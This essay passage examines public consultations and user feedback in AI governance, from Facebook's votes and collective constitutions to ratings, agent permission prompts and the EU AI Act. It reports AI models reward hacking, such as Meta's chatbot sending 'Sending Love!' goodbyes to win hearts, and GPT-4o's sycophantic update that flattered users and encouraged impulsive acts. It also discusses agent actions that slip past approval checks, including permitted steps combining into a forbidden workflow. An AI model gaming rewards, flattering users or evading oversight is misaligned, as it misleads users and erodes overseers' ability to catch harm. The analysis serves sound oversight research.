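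These models and experiments concern questions with a right answer that everyone wants to find, which roughly describes whether a merger will make money. But people can know all the facts and still disagree about how much risk a chatbot should take when it discusses medicine with strangers. On questions like this, a well-informed delegate is useful only if she also shares the values of the people she represents. A developer that decides on behalf of its silent users may know far more about the chatbot than they do, but it also has its own money at stake.

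## Public votes and consultations on how AI should behave

Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook let its users vote on changes to the site's terms and privacy policy. Hardly any did, and the company ended the votes. The best-documented consultations on AI have instead recruited people, often about a thousand at a time, to give their views.

### Facebook's user votes

*A Democracy called Facebook* describes how Facebook put a proposed change to a vote only if it attracted 7,000 comments. The result was binding only if 30% of active users voted. Over three years, just two of eleven proposals attracted enough comments, and Facebook generally adopted the others without a vote.

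An earlier vote, in April 2009, had asked users to choose between two lengthy sets of policy documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). The Daily Dot gives the figures for the two votes in 2012:

| Vote | Votes cast | Share of users | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | about 640,000 | 0.32% | Facebook waived the threshold and accepted the result, about 75% for the new terms |
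| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | Below the threshold, so only advisory |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.07% | Below the threshold; Facebook adopted changes that 88% of voters opposed |

Few people knew about the June vote. Facebook notified only the two million or so users who followed its governance page, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Your voice your vote*, which calls the exercise a farce. Even if all of them had voted, turnout would have been only about 0.2%.

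In November Facebook proposed to end the voting system (DW, *Facebook to end user vote*, 2012). Users had one last vote on this and other changes, including one that would let Facebook share data with affiliates such as Instagram. This time the company emailed more than a billion people about the vote (Talking Points Memo, *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*). In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012) reported for Facebook that 589,141 of the 668,872 voters wanted to keep the old rules, and that the new ones would take effect that day.

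Vanguard's voting programme drew 2.3% of eligible investors, more than 30 times the turnout in Facebook's vote. The way small shareholders decide whether voting is worth the effort helps to explain Facebook's low turnout. Users had to compare long legal documents, and a single vote had practically no chance of making the result binding.

### How the threshold turned silence into a veto

Facebook's user vote in December 2012 would have been binding only if about 300 million people had voted, some 450 times the actual turnout. Below that number, the company could decide for itself, so users who didn't vote in effect left the decision to Facebook.

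A threshold like this can even make voting backfire. Suppose a site has 100 users and needs 30 votes for a binding result. Twenty users oppose a change the site wants to make and 12 support it. If they all vote, the result is binding and the change fails. If three of the supporters don't vote, the total falls to 29, the result isn't binding, and the site can make the change.

Companies have to seek votes to reach a quorum, but Facebook could go ahead with its changes whenever turnout fell short. If the old terms had stayed in force unless 30% of users voted, the same low turnout would have blocked the changes. A turnout threshold favours the outcome that takes effect when too few people vote, and the choice of that outcome can matter more than the percentage.

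Some turnout threshold was still defensible, since without one 589,141 people would have decided for over a billion. Those people may have been very different from other users, and nobody could tell from the vote. But Facebook also had no evidence that the users who didn't vote agreed with it.

eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper* reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argued that 30% turnout was hard to reach in one week. Facebook seems to have accepted the point in 2009, when it promised to lower the threshold, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*. The threshold was still 30% in 2012, and Facebook applied it when most voters opposed the new terms, although it had waived the requirement earlier when most voters supported them.

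### From a thousand people to a set of principles

By 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was using Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic had written its own constitution, but that year it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, to ask members of the public to write one.

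For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, matching them to the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends and family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter may have excluded a large part of the public. The researchers cite a finding that only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it in March 2023.

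Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add statements for others to vote on. They had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Together they cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, which is not far above that threshold. They also submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no way to do so. That statement would be harder to call irrelevant now that AI agents can send messages.

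The researchers wanted principles that people with different outlooks could accept. Software sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they had voted, with one group nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement then got a score:

score = *P*(agree in A) × *P*(agree in B)

Here *P* is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. Suppose everyone in the larger group agrees with a statement, but only 70% of the smaller group does. Overall support is about 89%, but the score is 0.70, so the statement is excluded. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and is included.

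*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the exercise as a step towards more democratic AI but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects the smaller group better than a simple majority vote would, but it does not protect a minority whose members are spread across both groups, as people with a particular disability might be.

The public constitution and Anthropic's each contained 95 distinct ideas, and about half of their concepts overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used. The models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who compared the models found them about equally helpful. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard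 test. It was also more likely to answer some contentious factual questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

The public constitution did not make the model's opinions more like the public's. On questions from opinion surveys, its answers matched Americans' answers two or three percentage points less well than the other model's did, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. The participants may have wanted this, since people with strong political views can still prefer a chatbot that stays out of politics.

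The comparison shows that public input can change a model's behaviour if the developer uses it. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed the public's principles, and they did not ask participants what the model should do when two principles conflict.

### Judging answers instead of writing rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, its counterpart to Anthropic's constitution, is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. To compare it with public opinion, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the US (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language.

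Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. The participants did not read the Spec. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. They differed most often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

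The 80% agreement rate is weaker evidence than it seems for OpenAI's conclusion that people "largely agree" with its Spec. If agreement means preferring the same one of two answers, choosing at random would produce 50% agreement. The ranking model had also learned from data on human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it may have matched people's choices partly because of that training rather than because of the Spec. OpenAI also chose the prompts and the answers.

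Where the two rankings differed, researchers and AI models drafted changes to the Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists wider permission for general political content as adopted, and tailored political content and erotica as not adopted. OpenAI was cautious because participants had judged each answer in isolation, without considering risks such as mass political manipulation or harm to children. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

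A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published the participants' own criteria for good answers, after removing unusable entries such as "+1" and "I like this". The criteria often conflict. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context. The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt, but warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

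They tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original study. People preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. That is better than chance but would be a poor basis for claiming to know what any individual wants.

### Consultations in many countries

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has since run a much larger programme called Global Dialogues. In 2025 it held six rounds with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries, according to CIP's *Democracy and AI*. It used stratified sampling, which means dividing a population into groups, for example by age or region, and recruiting people from each. Participants discussed the issues using AI translation and moderation before giving their judgements, so their answers should be more considered than those in an ordinary poll.

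Fifty-eight percent of respondents thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, but only 28% agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated that this would give a better outcome. Many people evidently think AI might decide well but don't want it to have the final say.

CIP reports that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the results to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. It doesn't name any model or policy that these organisations changed as a result. In a related project, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives in the US helped to define political bias in AI, and CIP turned their views into 400 test prompts and 107 criteria. Developers can run such tests on any model, and outsiders can use them to check a developer's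 claims.

In December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude.ai users to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears. Nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries did so within a week (Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*). They discussed how AI affects their lives but did not vote on rules for Claude. Anthropic's research team says it uses such findings to change Claude's behaviour and design new evaluations (Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*).

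A month later Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. According to *Claude's Constitution*, "many people at Anthropic and beyond" contributed to it, as did several Claude models. In May 2026 the company announced discussions with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. These discussions are meant to influence the constitution, according to xskill's Russian-language summary, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. One idea from them has already led to an experiment in which Claude got a tool that reminds it of its ethical commitments at important moments. So a few invited experts can have a traceable effect, although nobody elected them to speak for their traditions.

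Campaigners also want the public to take part in international talks. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) describes plans to design a citizens' track for the United Nations' dialogue on AI, which is separate from CIP's programme.

### Open calls and recruited panels

The response rate of an open call is easy to calculate if the organiser publishes how many people it invited. Facebook's was 0.07%. If Anthropic's open invitation reached ten million people, fewer than 1% took part. A recruited panel has no comparable figure, because a survey company keeps approaching people until it has filled its quotas. Anthropic's panel of 1,002 people was as large as the researchers wanted, regardless of how many others had ignored the request or never joined a survey panel.

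Recruiting participants lets the organiser correct for only some nonresponse bias. Matching participants to the population by age and income prevents young or rich people from dominating the result, but it doesn't correct for traits the organiser hasn't measured, such as an interest in technology or the patience to fill in surveys. OpenAI said that requiring its panel to read English introduced selection bias.

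Open calls have less protection against self-selection. Anthropic's 81,000 interviews came only from people who already used Claude and were willing to talk to an AI. Someone who avoids chatbots, or whose only contact with AI was having a job application rejected by it, would not have been invited. But a sample this large helps the organiser find unusual experiences that a panel of 1,000 would miss. Open calls are therefore a reasonable way to find out what problems exist, though they give poor estimates of how common those problems are.

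Recruited participants also seem fairly willing to return. If OpenAI invited its whole original panel to the follow-up, about two-thirds came back, and if it invited fewer, the rate was higher. That is far above the rate for any retail shareholder campaign, but these people had already volunteered once. Organisers can use returning participants to see whether opinions change, as CIP hopes to do with long-term panels from 2026. Over time, though, participants may learn so much about AI that they no longer resemble the public they are supposed to represent.

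### Whether advice is enough

ITPro reported that researchers dismissed Facebook's 2009 vote as "democracy theatre" because they thought the company wanted to appear to involve users in order to ward off criticism. A similar objection applies to consultations on AI. Facebook at least promised to follow its users' vote under certain conditions, whereas an AI developer remains free to ignore the opinions it gathers, however carefully it gathers them.

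The developer also chooses the questions. Anthropic's and OpenAI's panels both considered how a model should behave, but not whether the company should release it or how fast it should build the next one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and worry that work like theirs could distract from public input into such decisions.

Even on behaviour, the public has more influence over some rules than others. The Model Spec ranks its instructions, and OpenAI says public input is less likely to change the higher-level ones. Under the October 2026 version, OpenAI still writes the Spec and sets the boundaries (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Users can explicitly override its user-level principles (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). The public's advice is therefore likely to matter most where people can already change the model's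 behaviour themselves.

Defenders of advisory input can reply that it is useful even when it isn't binding. Schrage said that comments from users and discussions with regulators had led Facebook to clarify its proposals on privacy controls and data sharing. If so, the 20,000 or so comments achieved more than the 668,872 votes. This is the company's own account, and the regulators may have had more influence than the users. But users can point out a problem in a comment that the company then fixes at little expense, while a vote against the whole package shows only that they are unhappy.

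There are also good reasons not to let these panels decide. A thousand people who each briefly ranked chatbot answers had no chance to study how criminals or political campaigns might exploit a permissive rule. OpenAI's staff can study this, and the company has to answer for the consequences. If a binding vote were open to everyone, a small, organised group could win it.

These are reasons for a developer to keep some discretion, but not unlimited discretion. OpenAI published its participants' responses with an account of what it had adopted and refused, so outsiders can argue about whether the refusals were reasonable. A developer could go further and promise to adopt any proposal with, say, 70% support unless it publishes a specific reason not to. It would keep the final decision but could no longer quietly ignore the public. Without such a commitment, a consultation mainly gives a developer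 better information for doing what it already wanted to do.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of AI. But OpenAI can decline the input it receives, so the process does not give humanity control over the company.

### Whether being ignored puts people off

Facebook's user votes give little support to the idea that people stop responding once they see that their answers change nothing. Turnout fell by almost nine-tenths between 2009 and June 2012, but Facebook had accepted the 2009 result, so users had not yet seen it disregard a vote. After the June vote failed to bind the company, the number of voters nearly doubled in December.

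The three Facebook votes are too different to settle whether being ignored discourages people from voting again. Facebook publicised the December vote far more widely, and users were about to lose the right to vote. Being ignored in June might have discouraged some people while Facebook's emails brought in others. We would need to know whether the same people voted both times, which the totals don't show.

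Evidence from elsewhere is no more conclusive about whether people stop participating when their input has no effect. Some retail shareholders vote even at companies where a single owner controls the result, so lack of influence does not deter everyone. Many members of the German Pirate Party stopped using its voting system, but they were unhappy about how much power a few delegates had, not about the party ignoring the results. OpenAI's participants returned at a high rate, but the company had acted on some of what they told it.

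An organiser could test whether people are less likely to return after learning that some of their proposals were refused. It would tell a random half of a consultation's participants which of their proposals it had adopted and which it had refused, then invite everyone to the next consultation. If fewer of the informed half returned, the organiser would have to choose between being open about its decisions and keeping its participants, unless it was willing to adopt more of their proposals.

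## Ratings, approvals and reviews in everyday AI use

Most people who use AI will never sit on a developer's panel, but during ordinary use they are asked to rate an answer, approve an agent's action, or check a system's output before it takes effect. Users ignore nearly all requests for ratings but answer nearly all requests for approval, because the work stops until they do. Many approve without looking at what they are approving.

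### How many answers people rate

Google's software developers have a coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for each answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined about 6,300 conversations that 372 of these developers had with it over nine weeks. The developers rated at least one answer in about 2% of the conversations, and only about 200 of some 36,000 turns overall, or 0.6%.

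Rates elsewhere are similar or lower. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports that users of an AI research tool rated fewer than 2% of its reports. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that users of a website where an AI system reviews scientific papers voted on about 2.5% of the system's comments. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found only 65 uses of the dislike button in a sample of 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese assistant.

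As with shareholders, the feedback rate depends on what one counts. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that in 2022, 31% of a research chatbot's users gave a rating, 19% of conversations contained one, and users rated just under 5% of the chatbot's messages. These users had agreed to share their conversations for research, so they may have been keener than most to give feedback.

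Users of that chatbot gave a thumbs-down to only 2.2% of messages. Paid workers checked a sample of the unrated messages and judged 82.5% of them good, so about one in six was bad. For every message that a user marked as bad, seven or eight bad ones therefore went unmarked.

Some people don't know that they can give ratings. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of the 78 who reported giving no feedback through the site, about a third said they were unaware of the option, which was the most common reason. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 32 AI products that ask for feedback. They often saw hard-to-find buttons, unclear wording, and little attention to what users would get out of giving feedback.

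Google's developers presumably knew about the buttons. Nam and colleagues say the developers lacked the motivation to interrupt their work to use them, as one would expect from the calculation for a single rating.

The people who give ratings are probably not typical users. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, daily users were more likely than others to use the thumbs buttons, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments. The survey is only weak evidence of nonresponse bias in ratings, because it was not representative and dates from ChatGPT's first months, when most users were early adopters.

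AI companies can also look for signs of dissatisfaction that users give without being asked. Nam and colleagues used a model to classify the tone of developers' messages and got a positive or negative signal on about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as from the buttons. Hong and colleagues found over 15,000 cases in which users repeated or reworded a request, compared with the 65 dislikes. These signals are harder to interpret, however, because a user may repeat a request just to see another version.

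A more worrying flaw in asking a model to guess what silent users thought is that models miss bad experiences more often than good ones. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models on conversations that had gone well or badly for the user, and every model was better at recognising the good ones. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, identified 89% of the good experiences but only 61.5% of the bad. A developer that relied on such a model would overestimate how happy its users were.

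### How ratings change a chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's researchers trained a chatbot on users' reactions. Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message to add a heart, and about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers collected a million examples, raising the proportion with hearts to 10% so that there were enough to learn from. They trained a second model on these examples to predict hearts, then used its scores to train the chatbot. Separate scores for helpfulness and safety were meant to keep the chatbot from becoming less helpful or less safe as it was trained to get more hearts.

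In a live test, the chatbot version trained with the most weight on heart reactions received 28% more of them than the ordinary version. If the ordinary version got 100 hearts per 100,000 messages, this version would get 128. The training changed how the chatbot talked to everyone, including people who had never reacted to anything. Its tone became more "positive and bubbly", and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

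Too much weight on hearts also led to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The chatbot began to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often gave hearts when they ended a conversation warmly, so affectionate goodbyes scored well. The model that predicted hearts also sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, because people seldom react warmly when a chatbot refuses a request.

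*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a similar problem with thumbs-up ratings. Users often skipped the button when a chatbot asked a useful clarifying question, then pressed it when they got the final answer. A model trained on these ratings therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. The developers used the model's predictions only as an additional score when choosing among candidate answers, not to train their chatbot directly.

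People may also reward answers that are bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead her to act against them. In one pattern, users sent romantic messages that Claude had written, word for word. In the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm had a higher rate of thumbs-up ratings than average. The severe kinds occurred in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations, and some users may prefer to defer to an AI. But if people like such answers at the time, persuading more of them to give ratings would not solve the problem.

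### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

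OpenAI had some warning, because several of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the model did well on the standard tests, and the release process included no test for sycophancy. A small trial suggested that users liked the new model. OpenAI trusted the trial over the testers, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The trial was a poor check on the training because both relied partly on thumbs ratings. A model that has learned to please the people who leave ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts their ratings, and people who don't leave ratings then get the model that the raters preferred.

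It isn't clear how much user ratings contributed to GPT‑4o's sycophancy. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem more generally to too much attention to short-term feedback. Although the ratings were a poor target for training, user feedback helped alert the company to the problem within two days of the release.

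### Saying yes without looking

Developers can count how often users ignore a rating button, but a user who approves a permission prompt without checking it still leaves a response on record. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that a user is careless, since most requests are probably safe. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous. A careful user refuses those 20 and 10 others she doesn't want, while a careless user refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97% of the requests, but the careless user stops, on average, fewer than one of the 20 dangerous actions.

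To measure how closely people look, researchers need to know which requests they should have refused. Anthropic arranged this by hiring 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one of the ordinary prompts. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, a model that decides whether an action may go ahead. The published totals imply these results:

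| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check stopped 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, only six more than the automated check stopped alone.

There are reasons to discount this result, which Anthropic used to justify a change to its product. The testers' own projects weren't at risk, so they had less reason to read the prompts than a developer at work. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands the automated check would have blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command. But even if developers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the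 testers did, they would miss more than half.

Users who don't want to study an approval prompt approve it anyway, much like funds that let software submit their advisors' voting recommendations. Small shareholders who don't want to study a ballot usually leave it blank instead. The response rates for these users and funds are close to 100%, but they don't show how carefully anyone considered the decisions.

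The turnout calculation can explain why a user approves requests without reading them, even though her answer is decisive. Suppose one request in 10,000 would do $1,000 worth of damage, and she would recognise it if she read it. Reading a request then saves her ten cents on average. If reading takes 20 seconds and her time is worth $60 an hour, it costs her 33 cents, so she is better off clicking yes without reading. She has even less reason to read if the damage would fall on someone else.

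Users approve nearly every command Claude Code asks to run, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks. Plans come up less often than permission prompts, and a bad one can waste an hour. Some of these rejections reflect taste rather than concern about safety, but they show that users will read a request when it affects the result they want.

Reading an AI agent's approval prompt may not be enough to tell what the agent will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

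Approval prompts that deal with one action at a time can also hide the actions' combined effect. An agent might have permission to read a customer list and to send emails, but not to email the list to an outsider. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment on this problem, in which 80 volunteers approved or refused an agent's requests. Some saw a conventional prompt, while others also saw the relevant policy and the agent's earlier actions.

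People do not necessarily supervise an agent better by deciding in advance what it may do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that the participants wrote themselves blocked fewer actions that went too far than approving each action or letting a model decide. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

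### Fatigue or a sensible change of method

In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls the gradual loss of attention "approval fatigue". Its experiment gives this explanation some support. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The later commands were no safer, so the drop looks like fatigue. But if the timing wasn't random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

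Other figures suggest that people learn a better way to supervise. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

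The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasises instead that experienced users don't intervene much more often. That seems a fair reading of a four-percentage-point increase. New users who approve each step can stop Claude by refusing a request, so they have less need to interrupt. People who persist for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the beginning, in which case the figures do not show individual users changing their habits.

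Anthropic found that 32% of users' interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users were often steering the work towards a better result, which doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous command in time.

Developers' accounts fit both explanations. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely they checked an agent depended on the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. Checking less is reasonable when the risk is low, but a command is no less risky when the developer is short of time.

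In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't. This may be because they used agents more, but the result suggests that warnings about the risks will not be enough to make people read approval prompts.

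Some people answered the survey itself carelessly. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions, and discarded 251 because the respondents had finished too quickly. Five of the other discarded submissions included text identifying them as coming from bots or language models.

Watching for trouble is a sensible way to supervise work that can be undone. A developer who notices that an agent has misunderstood the task can stop it and restore the old code. She can't reverse the mistake if the agent has already published a password or deleted the only copy of a file. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from its business customers' agents were irreversible. But an agent that takes thousands of actions will still take some irreversible ones, and approval in advance matters most for these.

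In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Unless users choose otherwise, a model now approves or blocks most actions, and users get prompts again only if it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In October, the company announced that it would extend this default to most Claude apps.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have given the agent different kinds of work, and a model graded the sessions. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is compatible with its experiment, because people may pay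 more attention to one important change than to their sixtieth routine prompt.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of reviewers

The same weakness threatens laws that rely on a person to review an AI system's decisions, because the reviewer may approve them without examining them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to guard against this rubber-stamping. It requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

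People who oversee high-risk AI systems must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits, at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

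Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act specifies what reviewers must be able to do, but it sets no minimum for the share of wrong outputs they must catch or the time they get for each case. Anthropic's testers could stop a dangerous command with one click, and most still approved it. A bank could likewise train its staff and give them a button to override the model, but leave them too little time to use it.

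Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, if developers who know about security problems are no more careful with approvals. But a bank employee reviewing loan refusals isn't trying to finish her own project, as a developer is, and she may fear being blamed for a mistake. The experiments on coding agents show that human checks can fail badly, but they don't measure how often such checks fail in a bank or a hospital.

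### Whether a duty to oversee can do harm

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring people to oversee government algorithms can be harmful as well as ineffective. Green examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, research suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because the promise of a human check reassures the public. When something goes wrong, the agency or the software's vendor can blame the official who approved the output, even though that person had little chance of catching the error.

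Suppose a benefits agency is considering a model that wrongly rejects 10% of valid claims. The agency might decide that this is too many to use the model without human review, but adopt it with review. If the reviewers catch 14% of the wrong rejections, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, the agency still wrongly rejects 8.6% of valid claims. More people may then lose benefits than if nobody had offered human review, because the agency might not have adopted the model without it.

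Green would therefore require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and that the proposed kind of oversight works in practice. The public could then examine this evidence and approve or reject the plan.

One reply is that the harm depends on what the agency would otherwise have done. If it would have used the model anyway, a reviewer who catches 14% of the errors is better than none. She can also listen to an applicant's explanation and notice facts the model didn't have. If the agency removed her because she misses most errors, the applicant would have no one to persuade.

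Another view is that poor oversight results partly from how organisations set up the task. People who approve 97% of commands reject 39% of plans, so the same users can be far more critical when they have fewer and more meaningful things to judge. On this view, lawmakers should require better conditions for reviewers instead of giving up on them. Article 14 partly does this by requiring providers to design systems for effective oversight.

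Both replies are sound, but neither removes the need for evidence that a particular review works. An agency that wants to count a human check as a safeguard should have to measure how many errors its reviewers catch under a realistic workload. Anthropic measured this for its permission prompts and stopped relying on them as the default. A government agency has less reason to run such a test voluntarily, because a bad result would undermine its case for using the algorithm.

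## Designs that raise participation, and what they cost

An organisation that asks people to oversee an AI system usually knows how many of them answered, because answers are easy to count. But the response rate can be close to 100% when hardly anyone has read the question. Real participation requires that a person answered, looked at the matter, and could have given a different answer. Most designs for raising participation increase the number of answers, but do nothing to help meet the other two requirements or make them harder to meet.

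### Measuring real participation

The response rate (the share of people asked who answered) does not measure whether they looked at the items. To find out, the organiser can plant a few items with known faults among the ordinary ones and count how many people catch them, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. Airport security systems similarly insert pictures of weapons into scans of harmless bags. The organiser must make sure that the planted errors never take effect, and each one takes up some of the reviewers' time.

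To check whether people are reading an opinion question, which has no wrong answer, the organiser can ask it twice, with the wording reversed the second time. Someone who agrees with both versions probably wasn't reading.

It is harder to measure whether people could have answered otherwise. One sign is the override rate, the share of cases in which people reject the recommended or preset answer. A rate near zero may mean that the recommendations are excellent or that nobody feels able to reject them. A higher rate means little if people reject at random, for example 30% of both sound and faulty recommendations. The organiser should therefore plant some errors and compare how often people reject them with how often they reject sound recommendations. A reviewer who rejects 60% of the errors and 5% of the sound recommendations can tell them apart.

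The organiser should also check what burden a refusal places on the person who makes it. If a bank employee can approve a model's decision with one click but must write a page of reasons to reverse it, she has much less freedom to disagree in practice than the rules allow.

A higher response rate can come with worse oversight. Suppose a company plants 100 errors among the requests it sends staff for approval. Under one design, staff answer 97% of the requests but catch only 14% of the errors in them, or about 14 errors. Under another, they answer 40% and catch 60% of the errors in those, or 24 errors. The second design is better, provided that the system doesn't treat unanswered requests as approved.

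### Making it easier to answer

*Everything is Rational Apathy* (The Activist Investor, 2024) observes that most proposals for overcoming rational apathy try to reduce the effort of voting, because raising the value of a single vote is harder. The best shareholder evidence for reducing effort is the three-point rise in turnout when companies mailed a form that people could send back.

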